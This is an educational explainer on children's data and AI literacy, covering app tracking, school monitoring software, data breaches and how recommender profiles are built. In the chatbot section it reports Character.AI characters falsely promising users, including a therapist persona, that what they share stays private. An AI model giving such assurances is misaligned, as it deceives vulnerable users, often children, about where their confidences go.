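# Teaching children about data, AI and online influence: surveillance, profiling and behavioural engineering

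## What are data literacy and AI literacy, and why do they now include surveillance?

Data literacy is the ability to understand how people and machines produce, read and use data, including data about oneself. AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two overlap because most current AI systems learn from data, and much of that data comes from their users.

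Data literacy used to mean mostly working with figures, such as collecting measurements, reading graphs and drawing sound conclusions from tables. Early definitions of AI literacy dealt mainly with how machines learn and how people can work with them. Researchers have since called for both to include the data that companies and schools hold about pupils, and the use of that data to influence them. They are responding to datafication, the turning of everyday activity into data that a computer can store and analyse. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier popularised the word in their 2013 book *Big Data*.

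### One day, three kinds of data

Ella, an invented twelve-year-old, opens an account for the building game Minecraft before school and enters an email address and her date of birth. Her father adds his card details. On the bus she scrolls through short videos, stops for forty seconds on one about ponies, and moves on without pressing anything. At school she does maths exercises on a tablet. In the evening she posts a photograph of her dog, then asks a chatbot what to do about a friend who has stopped replying.

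The legal scholar Simone van der Hof sorted such data by how it comes about in *I Agree. . . Or Do I?* (2017), an article on children's consent. Data given is what Ella knowingly supplies, such as her date of birth, the photograph and her message to the chatbot. Data traces are records of her behaviour, such as the forty-second pause, the phone's location on the bus and perhaps the time she took over each sum. Inferred data is what a system concludes from all this. The system might conclude that Ella likes ponies, or that she is lonely, though she never said either.

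Van der Hof described data traces as data "given off", a phrase that goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who separated what people express on purpose from what their manner gives away. Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri used the plainer label "data traces" when they adapted the scheme at the London School of Economics for a study of children's privacy.

These kinds of data overlap somewhat. Ella's photograph is data given, but the file may also record when and where she took it, and those details are traces. Inferred data also depends partly on other people. Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding*, explain that a platform can fill the gaps in one user's record by comparing that user with similar ones. The platform can therefore record a guess about something Ella has never shared.

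This distinction matters for teaching because the familiar online-safety advice never to post an address or phone number covers only data given. Commercial services rely heavily on all three kinds, according to Livingstone and colleagues. Schools and other institutions mainly hold data given, but they increasingly add inferred data through learning analytics, software that draws conclusions about pupils from records of their schoolwork.

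### Surveillance, profiling and the feed

The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details, for purposes that include influence, management and protection. By this definition, a parent who tracks a child's phone is also practising surveillance. In *eLaw professor*, an essay on children's rights online, van der Hof illustrates why digital surveillance is easy to overlook. She asks the reader to imagine a five-year-old playing football with a friend while a group of people stand around them writing everything down. Any parent would object to that at a playground, but software records children out of sight.

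Some researchers call surveillance through data "dataveillance", a word that the computer scientist Roger Clarke coined in the 1980s. Leiden University's *Prevent children becoming victims of a data-driven world* (2022) applies it to children monitored from birth by smartphones and fitness trackers, and asks what it means to grow up where data increasingly defines who a child is. That question is broader than privacy in the usual sense of keeping secrets. According to Van der Hof, surveillance is the default because most of the companies behind children's apps and services built their business on it.

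Profiling is automated processing of these records that sorts or scores a person by inferred traits, interests or likely behaviour. Engagement is a user's measured interaction with content, including time spent looking at it, so Ella's forty seconds count even though she pressed nothing. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content each user sees. Vartiainen and colleagues chose data collection, profiling, engagement and recommending as the basic concepts for their lessons in Finnish schools. The four form a cycle in which the platform builds a profile from a user's traces, uses the profile to pick the next video, and measures engagement with that video, which leaves more traces.

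Behavioural engineering is the use of data and design to steer what people do, often without their noticing, and the term needs more care than the others.

### Where "behavioural engineering" comes from

The idea of behavioural engineering comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what people and animals do rather than what they might be thinking. Its best-known figure, B. F. Skinner, showed that a rat will press a lever more often if it gets food for doing so, and that the experimenter can change the pattern of pressing by changing when the food arrives. Skinner believed the same methods could improve human society, and described a community built on them in his 1948 novel *Walden Two*. *The Psychiatric Nurse as a Behavioral Engineer*, a 1959 paper by Teodoro Ayllon and Jack Michael, described how nurses changed patients' conduct by giving or withholding attention. Ayllon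 and Michael used "engineer" as a neutral description of the nurse's job.

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg began to study "persuasive technology", meaning interactive computer systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. A typical example is a program that helps someone to stop smoking. Fogg's definition excluded systems that coerce or deceive their users.

The darker sense comes mainly from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard Business School. Zuboff argues, roughly, that internet companies collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses, mainly advertisers. Predictions are worth more when they come true more often, so companies have a motive to control people's behaviour by nudging them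 towards what was predicted. Zuboff usually calls this "behavioural modification" and treats Skinner as one of its intellectual ancestors. Critics reply that Zuboff believes too much of what the companies tell their advertisers.

Education researchers have adopted the term "behaviour engineering" loosely. *Media Literacy Education in the Age of Machine Learning* (Valtonen, Tedre and colleagues, 2019) applies "attention engineering" and "behavior engineering" to techniques that keep users on a platform for longer. Elsewhere, the article extends behaviour engineering to the targeting of made-up stories and mentions it alongside the swaying of elections. Getting Ella to watch one more video is much easier than changing how her father votes, so evidence that a technique can do the first doesn't show that it can do the second. "Engineering" also implies that the method works reliably. Some writers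 prefer "persuasive design" or "nudging", which don't imply this as strongly. In a classroom, the term is more useful if it means an attempt to steer people, whether or not it succeeds.

### Why judging messages stopped being enough

Media education taught pupils to deal with influence long before data and AI literacy did. It focused on messages, and Rasi, Vuojärvi and Ruokamo (2019) list its usual competencies as accessing, analysing, evaluating and creating them. Valtonen and colleagues describe a typical tool, an eight-step checklist for spotting fake news from the International Federation of Library Associations. Pupils ask, among other things, who wrote the story, when it appeared, what other sources support it and whether it might be a joke.

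The checklist suits media that show everyone the same content, such as a printed newspaper. Valtonen and colleagues call traditional newsmaking a "glass box" because an outsider could in principle trace who gathered a story, who edited it and why it ran, and then criticise those choices. On social media, software puts together a separate feed for each user, and the companies keep their methods secret. Even with full access, an engineer often could not explain why a large neural network (a program that sets its own internal values by learning from examples) produced a particular result.

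Suppose a boy's feed shows him forty stories about violent crime in a week. All of them are true, properly sourced and recent, so they pass the checklist. He may still get a badly wrong idea of how dangerous his town is, because the selection of stories is skewed. To notice this, he has to know that the stories were selected for him in particular, and that his habit of stopping at such stories probably influenced the selection.

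Computing lessons did not fill the gap either. Valtonen and colleagues trace them from early experiments with programming in schools, through "computer literacy" courses in how to use a word processor or a database, to the popularity after 2006 of "computational thinking", which means breaking problems into steps that a computer could carry out. Most of this teaching concerned programs whose rules a person had written by hand, whereas the systems behind a feed mostly get their behaviour from data. A pupil could therefore learn to program quite well and still not understand why a feed keeps showing ponies.

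The article proposes joining the two subjects. It lists seven topics for media education, including tracking, recommender systems and attention engineering, and holds that pupils can begin on all of them without writing code. It argues for a curriculum and reports no trial with pupils. It also claims that people cannot critically evaluate what they see in their feeds unless they understand some of the algorithms' principles, which is too strong. A pupil who knows nothing about algorithms can still find out that a story is false, but cannot judge the choice of stories. This narrower claim is enough to justify the new lessons. It is unclear whether ordinary teachers could give them, since the article cites a national survey in which most Finnish teachers lacked the skills to bring computational thinking into their own subjects.

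### From data literacy to data agency

Public scandals made the case for data literacy more urgent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet and telephone data intelligence agencies collected. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the Facebook data of tens of millions of people to profile voters. In *Personal data literacies*, Luci Pangrazio and Neil Selwyn (2019) gave both scandals as reasons for teaching people about the data they generate when they use digital technology.

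Their framework has five domains. Data identification means recognising personal data and its types. Data understandings cover where the data comes from and what happens to it. Data reflexivity means considering what the resulting profiles and predictions imply for oneself and others. Data uses are practical skills for managing data, such as changing privacy settings. Data tactics include resistance, such as feeding a service misleading information. So by 2019, a data literacy framework already went well beyond reading graphs.

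*Critical big data literacy* became another name for the same goal. *What is critical big data literacy and how can it be implemented?* (2020) argues that, besides skill with digital tools, citizens need to reflect on the constant collection of their data and challenge the myth that big data is objective.

Tedre, Vartiainen and colleagues (2020), at the University of Eastern Finland, distinguish data agency from data literacy in *Machine learning introduces new perspectives to data agency in K–12 computing education* ("K–12" is the American term for primary and secondary schooling). They describe data literacy as knowing what data one creates, what happens to it and with what consequences. They define data agency as the will and ability to use what one knows to change something in one's own digital surroundings. Ella has some data literacy if she knows that the video app recorded her pause,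 and she shows data agency if she decides that she minds, then finds and uses the setting that clears her viewing history. A pupil who trains a small AI system of her own also shows data agency, because the Finnish group includes making things with data as well as defending oneself against its collection.

Kahila, Vartiainen and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Framework for Cultivating Children's Data Agency and Creative Abilities*, use the new term because, in their view, frameworks for AI and data literacy usually list abstract competencies without connecting them to everyday life or the power to change it. They name surveillance and behaviour engineering among the problems that make this power necessary. One difficulty with the definition is that the will belongs to the child, but the ability depends partly on what the service allows. Livingstone and colleagues observe that children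 have little influence over commercial services offered on take-it-or-leave-it terms. If the app has no setting that clears the history, Ella has less data agency for a reason unrelated to her education.

### Three aims under one name

AI literacy has an even wider range of meanings. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found the term applied to activities as different as kindergarten children playing with social robots and computer science students practising writing instructions for a language model. They sorted the studies by whether the researchers treated AI as a set of technical details, a tool, or a force in society and culture. These categories follow the "Dagstuhl triangle", a German model of digital education. About 30 computer scientists, education researchers, teachers and representatives of IT companies and foundations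 developed the model together, according to *Education in the Digital Networked World* (2017).

This gives schools three aims. A lesson about chatbots can teach pupils to use AI well, by asking a clear question and checking the answer. It can explain how AI works, perhaps by having pupils train a simple model and watch it make mistakes. Or it can teach them to question the power behind AI: who keeps Ella's message about her friend, what the company may do with it, who earns money when she comes back tomorrow, and who decided all this. Surveillance belongs mostly to the third aim, but the second helps, because it is hard to question an inference without knowing that machines make them. Pupils who achieve one aim may not achieve the others. They can become very good at getting answers from a chatbot without ever wondering where their messages go. Gu and Ericson treat the social effects of AI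 as connected to its technical workings but distinct from them.

The standard definitions of AI literacy combine several aims. The most widely cited, published by Duri Long and Brian Magerko in 2020, includes the competencies to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. The definition does not cover the data that an AI system may gather on the person using it. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. This June 2026 announcement of a joint framework with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the lack of a shared definition among the obstacles that schools face.

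The education writer Carl Hendrick questions whether AI literacy is a literacy at all. In *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, he argues that a new medium calls for the subject knowledge people already have, and that no teacher can plan a lesson around a "future-ready attitude" or assess one. This is a strong objection to lessons that aim to help pupils use AI well, because a pupil who knows some history is better placed to catch a chatbot's historical mistake than one who has practised writing prompts. It is a much weaker objection to lessons on data traces and inferred data. Ella will not learn from history that the app timed her pause over the ponies, and she would not have learned it from media education or computing as schools have usually taught them.

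## What data is collected about children, at home and at school?

Neither Ella nor her teacher can see what the video app records about her. Researchers can find out part of it by routing a phone's internet traffic through their own computer and reading what the phone sends. They learn what data leaves the phone and whose server receives it, but little about what the company then does with it. Evidence about how companies use the data comes mostly from court filings, data breaches and regulators who can demand answers.

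### Games, video and social media

*DiffAudit* (Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues, 2024) intercepted the traffic of six services: Duolingo, Quizlet, Roblox, TikTok, YouTube and Minecraft, which Ella opens before school. On each service, the researchers made one account for a child under 13, one for a teenager aged 13 to 15 and one for an adult. They then tried every feature they could find, in the app and on the website, and captured more than 440,000 outgoing requests.

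US law protects under-13s more strictly than adults, but all six services studied handled children's and adults' data in much the same way. Every service also collected identifiers and personal information before users logged in, when there was no way yet to know whether they were children. All but one passed some of this data to advertising and tracking companies.

An identifier is a code that stays the same from one visit to the next. Android phones, for example, have an advertising ID that apps can read. If a quiz app and a video app both send Ella's advertising ID to the same outside company, that company can tell that both apps are on the same phone, and can keep a single record of her quizzes and pony videos without knowing her name. Figueira and colleagues found that all but one of the services they tested sent identifiers together with personal information to the same outside companies.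 The tests date from late 2023 and cover only default settings, so some of the services may behave differently now.

Trackers usually get into an app through a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that the app's maker adds to show advertisements or count users. *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (Borcsiczky, Moog and Nelson, 2026) measured the resulting traffic in 50 free puzzle games. The researchers opened each game, waited for the first advertisement and closed the game soon afterwards. In that time, a game sent on average 219 requests to 22 internet domains. The advertising company AppLovin received about 41 of those requests.

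The games sent details such as the phone's model, time zone and battery level. Each detail reveals little by itself, but a combination can single out a phone even without an advertising ID, which is called fingerprinting. Some of the traffic was probably part of auctions in which advertisers bid for space on the screen. Companies that take part in an auction can collect data about the user even if they lose. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Mobilewalla, a data broker that had gathered the locations of more than 500 million people from auctions and sold the data.

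Most of the games asked for consent first. The consent screen in one sudoku game listed 297 companies that might process the player's data, and another game's screen listed 1,776. There was no single button for refusing everything. Borcsiczky and colleagues refused consent by hand in three games and found that this reduced traffic in the sudoku game but increased it in the other two. Software that blocked advertising domains worked much better, though it also removed the rewards players get for watching advertisements. Three games are too few to generalise from, and a rise in traffic doesn't prove that companies used the data to target anyone. Still, teaching pupils to press "refuse" may protect them less than they think.

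These were games for all ages. Games also did worst in *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026), where more of them than any other kind of app shared the phone's advertising ID without consent. The study analysed the traffic of 550 Android apps in spring 2025.

Intercepted traffic shows less about what a platform itself keeps, such as how long Ella watched each video. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies, including Meta, YouTube, ByteDance (which owns TikTok) and Snap, to answer questions about this. It published the results in *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024). According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the companies collected and kept large amounts of data about their users. The privacy group EPIC noted that they also gathered data on people who did not use their services. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, said that every company that allowed teenagers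 on its service collected their personal information, and that the services often treated them like adults.

The orders are now six years old, so the report is better read as history. More recently, in September 2025, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts reported that TikTok had collected sensitive information from large numbers of children. TikTok's rules barred those children from the platform, but its age checks failed to keep them out.

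None of these measurements supports the best-known figure on the subject, that advertising companies hold 72 million "data points" on a child by the age of 13. The figure comes from the company SuperAwesome, which thought the true number was probably higher, according to VideoWeek's *Ad Tech Collects 72 Million Data Points on the Average American Child* (2017). SuperAwesome sells "kid-safe" advertising, as MarTech explained when it repeated the figure, so it gains when parents and brands worry about ordinary advertising.

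The figure works out at about 15,000 data points a day from birth. That might not be absurd for an older child, since a puzzle game can send 219 requests before its first advertisement ends. But if a battery reading and a home address each count as one data point, the total gives a parent almost no idea of what anyone knows about the child.

Independent measurements have the opposite bias. Michigan Medicine's *Some Children at Higher Risk of Privacy Violations from Digital Apps* describes a study of the apps that young children used. The study's method tended to miss some transmissions, so its results are a minimum. In contrast to the tracking found in other apps, PBS KIDS, the children's service of the US public broadcaster, gave each user an identifier that worked only inside its own apps and that nobody could trace back to the child. PBS KIDS could still measure how its apps were performing,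 which suggests that much of the tracking elsewhere is a business choice.

### School software

Ella's parents could delete the video app, but it would be much harder to take her out of the maths exercises on the school's tablet, because the school chose the software and the class depends on it.

The largest audit of learning software dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had to move lessons online within weeks. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, examined 164 products that 49 countries had endorsed. It concluded in *Governments Harm Children's Rights* (2022) that 146 of them may have surveilled children and harvested their data. Its technical notes list 163 products: 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 that came as both.

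The full report, *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022), sorts the methods by what they reveal:

| What the product could find out | How |
|---|---|
| Which child this is | Identifiers in apps. On websites, canvas fingerprinting, in which the browser draws a hidden image that comes out slightly differently on different devices |
| Where the child is | Precise location from the phone, or a rough location on websites |
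| Who the child knows | Access to information such as the phone's list of contacts |
| What the child does in class | Advertising trackers, SDKs, recordings of a visit to a page, and key logging, which captures what someone types |
| What the child does elsewhere | Cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on other websites |

The word "may" in the finding is important because tracking code shows that a product can send data to an advertising company, but not that the company used the data to target a child. The audit also examined products during an emergency, and many of them have changed since. Human Rights Watch said that children, parents and teachers were largely not told about the tracking, which is plausible, since few teachers could have inspected the code.

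Later work suggests that the problem outlasted the pandemic. Figueira and colleagues tested six services and found that Quizlet, a study app that many pupils use for flashcards, contacted the most domains, at 532. Roblox was second, with 152.

Children's data can also have less protection when a teacher uses an app the school has not approved. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), a US study whose title quotes a teacher, found that teachers overwhelmingly kept using unapproved technology even when they knew that it broke legal rules. The study also reviewed the privacy policies of the 15 most popular apps. Five, including Quizlet and Khan Academy, promised to comply with the US law on pupils' records only when the school bought a licence. A teacher who asks a class to sign up for free may therefore be moving the children onto weaker terms without realising it.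 The review did not test whether the companies keep their promises.

The most sensitive school records have little to do with advertising. PowerSchool sells software that North American schools use to store pupils' records, and in December 2024 hackers stole many of them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025), the hackers used a contractor's stolen login details to enter PowerSchool's customer support site, and from there they reached the records of individual schools. BeyondMachines' *PowerSchool reports data breach* describes how they then used a maintenance tool meant for the company's engineers to export whole tables of data about pupils and teachers.

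The stolen databases held names, addresses, grade averages, bus stops, medical information, passwords and staff notes, according to Tech.co's *60 Million Students and Teachers Targeted in PowerSchool Data Breach*. Nearly all of this is "data given", which parents wrote on forms or staff typed in.

The PowerSchool data breach affected about 5.2 million Canadians, according to the Ontario privacy commissioner's findings in *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach*, a report republished by the privacy group FIPA. The often-quoted worldwide figure of 62 million pupils is the hackers' claim, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate because they were demanding a ransom. PowerSchool paid it, but the hackers then demanded more money from school boards, including Toronto's.

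The investigations that followed looked at the schools as much as the hackers. CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) reported that Ontario's commissioner advised school boards to stop collecting social insurance and health card numbers they did not need. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the breach exposed the health-plan numbers of 244,917 current and former pupils. The province's privacy commissioner concluded in Report P-2026-001 (2026) that the education department had no legal authority to collect those numbers. The department could have protected these pupils by not asking for the numbers on its forms, whereas lessons in data literacy would not have helped them.

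### Monitoring of pupils' devices and messages

Some schools also monitor what pupils write. Programs such as Gaggle, an American product, scan the documents, emails and messages in pupils' school accounts for words and images that might point to self-harm, violence or bullying. When the software flags something, it alerts the company or the school, and a member of staff decides whether to speak to the pupil, call the parents or, in the most urgent cases, involve the police. Schools say they want to find suicidal pupils in time to help them, and to prevent planned attacks.

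Andra Siibak, a media researcher at the University of Tartu, argues in the lecture slides *AI-põhised tehnoloogiad koolis* ("AI-based technologies in school") that monitoring software finds words easily but cannot judge their context. A program that searches pupils' writing for "bomb" or "shoot" may flag history homework on the Second World War, a book report on *To Kill a Mockingbird* or an excited post about a football match.

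Siibak puts the rate of such mistakes at 99 per cent but gives no source. Better evidence points to a lower but still high rate. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. In one case the software flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and removed them from the pupils' accounts.

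The software may still be worth using despite a high rate of false alarms. A head teacher might gladly read two pointless alerts for each real one if the real ones include a child in danger. But there is no good count of the children the software overlooks, or of those whom a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway. In 2023, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for studies of such software and found little evidence of either benefits or harms.

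In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group that campaigns on school monitoring, 44 per cent of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said that the police had contacted at least one pupil because of it. This isn't the share of pupils affected, since a teacher who had heard of one case at a school of a thousand pupils would answer yes. The survey does show that alerts regularly reach people outside the school.

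Monitoring can also change what pupils write. Siibak describes teenagers who write about their troubles in an online document and add plenty of swearing to trigger an alert, because they know no other way to reach a professional. Siibak calls this a sign that the school has too few psychologists, which seems a better reading than calling it a success for the software.

Other systems record pupils' bodies and moods. Siibak lists fingerprint readers at the toilets of a school in Australia, face recognition for paying for lunch in Britain and Poland, and a trial in China of headbands that measured pupils' brain activity to see whether they were concentrating. An Estonian app, Clanbeat, lets a class teacher see how pupils are sleeping and how they feel at the start of the day. Siibak and Kristjan Kikerpill call the wider trend *jubejälgimine*, roughly "creepy surveillance", by which they mean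 largely aimless monitoring that intrudes on private life to prevent some unspecified bad event. The term seems unfair to a school trying to prevent suicides, which has a clear aim even if its tools are poor, but it fits better where a school collects data on everyone's sleep in case something turns up.

Parents also monitor their children, sometimes with apps that expose the children's data to others. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared parental control apps from official stores with apps that parents have to install from elsewhere. In the second group, mSpy sent the phone's exact location to Amplitude, a company that analyses how people use apps. Kidlogger and TheOneSpy sent sensitive data without encryption, so someone on the same network could have read it.

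### Chatbots, companions and toys

A video app has to infer from pauses and clicks that Ella might be lonely, but she tells the chatbot about her troubles in her own words, often with names. Much of what she writes there would once have gone into a diary.

On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers. The service had 12 million monthly active users in autumn 2026, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

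The same filing quotes a chatbot telling a user that it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission, although the department found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". When consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). A twelve-year-old could hardly be expected to know that the character was producing likely words for a therapist and had no control over the company's servers.

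Such promises did not stop the company from trying to sell users' chat histories, along with its other assets, when it ran out of money. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The chat histories came from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes what a buyer would get. The chats covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some were sexually explicit exchanges with children. Each was linked to the user's profile and IP address, a number that can reveal a rough location. Where Character.AI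 had flagged a user as being at risk, the buyer would also get the risk score, which is inferred data.

The proposed terms of the Character.AI sale did not require the buyer to delete anyone's data on request or to follow the old privacy policy, which had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

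On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, since the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their characters and chat histories. It also said that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

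If the court holds the company to this, the states will have won much of what they asked for on children's behalf. But the company can only leave out accounts it knows to be children's, and a thirteen-year-old who signed up as twenty would count as an adult. Some children had a reason to sign up as adults after the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Leaving data out of the sale also doesn't delete it. And the buyer gets the company's AI models, which Jones suspects may derive from data the company had no right to collect.

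Toys extend this kind of recording to children who cannot write yet. A toy that holds a conversation usually sends the child's speech over the internet to a company's servers, where a language model produces the reply. Toys that can't hold a conversation can also expose children's data. CloudPets were soft animals that let children and relatives exchange voice messages, and in 2017 a security researcher revealed that the maker had left more than two million recordings exposed online. In September 2025 the US government accused Apitor, which makes programmable robots for children, of letting a Chinese company collect children's precise locations through the app that controls the robots. The tracker was in an SDK within the app, as it is in a puzzle game.

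### Records that start before consent and outlast childhood

Adults lose control of their data in all these ways too, but with children, other people make the first decisions. Parents buy the talking bear and accept its terms, and a school opens a file on a five-year-old who is too young to understand what it is. By the time Ella is old enough to object, other people hold years of records about her that she never agreed to and mostly doesn't know about.

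Children's data traces probably lose much of their commercial value quickly, because children change phones and interests. There is little evidence so far that advertising profiles from childhood follow people into adult life. School records matter for longer. The PowerSchool breach in Newfoundland and Labrador exposed social insurance numbers and health details of pupils and teachers "going back a number of years", according to the province's privacy commissioner. A former pupil can change a stolen password, but not a date of birth or a childhood diagnosis. Someone who steals a child's social insurance number may also be able to use it for years, since few families check for loans taken out in a child's name.

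Inferred data is a further concern, particularly where schools score pupils by predicted risk. Siibak and Giovanna Mascheroni warn that partial and simplified data about children may narrow their opportunities in ways they neither understand nor control. For example, a teacher who reads a new pupil's data may form an opinion of her before they meet.

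## How is a profile built, and how often is it wrong?

To turn a log of Ella's day into a profile, software has to convert her actions into numbers, add them up and compare her with other people. That is how a forty-second pause can lead to "likes ponies" or "seems lonely". The general method is well known and simple enough to work through by hand. A simulator that some Finnish schools use shows these steps on screen.

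### From actions to scores

Each time Ella does something in the app, it logs her account number, the video's number, the time and the action, such as "watched for 40 seconds". The uploader or another program also gives each video labels such as "ponies" or "football".

The software then gives each kind of action points based on how much interest it seems to show, and adds up the points to get an engagement score. Suppose that pausing on a video earns 1 point, watching one to the end earns 2 and pressing "like" earns 3. A pupil who watches two cat videos to the end, likes one of them and pauses on a third gets 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 points for cats.

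Outsiders rarely see how a real platform scores posts, but Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023. For each post, the system estimated how likely the user was to like it, repost it or reply to it, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply, even an insulting one, therefore counted as much as 27 likes. Employees chose these weights, and different ones would have put different posts at the top.

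Points record what someone did but not why. Ella may have stopped at the pony video because she loves ponies, because the pony looked hurt, or because her bus had arrived and she was putting the phone away. If her little brother borrows the phone, his cartoons go into her score too. So a profile can be wrong before anyone uses it to make a prediction.

Adding up the points by topic gives each pupil a short row of numbers. Here are three invented pupils:

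| Pupil | Cats | Football | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 1 |

### Comparing one pupil with another

A and B look alike, and C looks different. A common way to put a number on this is cosine similarity. Multiply the two pupils' scores topic by topic and add up the results. Then divide by the "length" of each row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared scores:

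similarity(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

For A and B this gives (8×7 + 1×2 + 0×0) ÷ (√65 × √53) = 58 ÷ 58.7, or about 0.99. For A and C it gives (8×0 + 1×9 + 0×1) ÷ (√65 × √82) = 9 ÷ 73.0, or about 0.12. When no score is negative, the result always lies between 0 (no shared interests) and 1 (the same interests in the same proportions). The totals don't matter, so a pupil with scores of 80, 10 and 0, who uses the app ten times as much as A, would match A perfectly.

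Now suppose that B also watches dog videos. A has never watched one, but because A and B are similar, the software predicts that A will like dog videos and puts one in A's feed. Recommending to one user what similar users have liked is called collaborative filtering. It doesn't require any information about what a dog is, or why someone who likes cats might like dogs. Large services do this with millions of users and videos, and usually compress the table first, but the principle is the same.

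A similarity of 0.99 can be based on very little evidence. A new pupil who has paused on one cat video and nothing else has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and her similarity to A is also 0.99. A careful engineer corrects for this by giving short histories less weight. A pupil with no history can't be compared with anyone, because the formula would divide by zero. This is one reason new apps ask people to pick a few interests when they sign up.

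The dog video is harmless, but the service can use the same arithmetic to guess things that A might want to keep private. If many pupils with A's habits have told the service that their parents are divorcing, it can guess that A's parents are too. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a 2022 survey, cites several studies that inferred sensitive traits of social network users from their social links. Even if A refuses to answer a question, A can't withdraw B's answer. Clearing A's history helps only for a while, because the service keeps the pattern it learned from everyone else and can apply it again once A has watched a few more videos. Advice that treats privacy as a matter of each pupil's own settings overlooks what the service can infer from other people's data.

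### Inferring traits that nobody disclosed

The best-known demonstration of profiling, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken personality tests through a Facebook app. The volunteers let the researchers see their "Likes", the pages and posts they had approved of by pressing a button. At the time, Likes were public by default.

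The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They compressed each row to 100 numbers, based on which Likes tend to go together. For each trait they already knew from profiles, photographs or surveys, they fitted a formula linking those numbers to the trait. They tested each formula on people they had left out when fitting it.

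The model correctly distinguished Black from white Americans in 95 per cent of cases, men from women in 93 per cent, gay from straight men in 88 per cent and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. It was least accurate, at 60 per cent, at predicting whether someone's parents had separated before that person turned 21. Some clues had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted, such as liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied on weaker and more popular clues, such as liking Britney Spears, and avoiding revealing pages would not have protected these users much.

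The 88 per cent is the model's AUC (area under the curve). Given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the model correctly identifies the gay man in 88 per cent of such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This does not mean that it labelled 88 of every 100 men correctly.

In practice, a company wants to know about a single user rather than compare such a pair. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the study counted as gay, so a program that called every man straight would have been right about more than 95 per cent of them but useless for identifying gay men. The AUC shows that Likes carry information about a trait, but not how sure anyone can be about one person, which depends on how common the trait is and where the company sets the threshold for deciding that someone has it.

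The figure for gay men also comes from testing the model only on men who had stated their sexual orientation in the "Interested in" field of their profile. Men who keep it secret may well behave differently online, and they have the most to lose from the inference. The volunteers were also mostly adults, with an average age of nearly 26.

For traits that come in degrees, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For "Openness", a personality trait that includes curiosity, it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's own scores when they take the same test twice. The model therefore looked nearly as good as the test, but a correlation of 0.50 also means that the test was not very good at measuring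 Openness.

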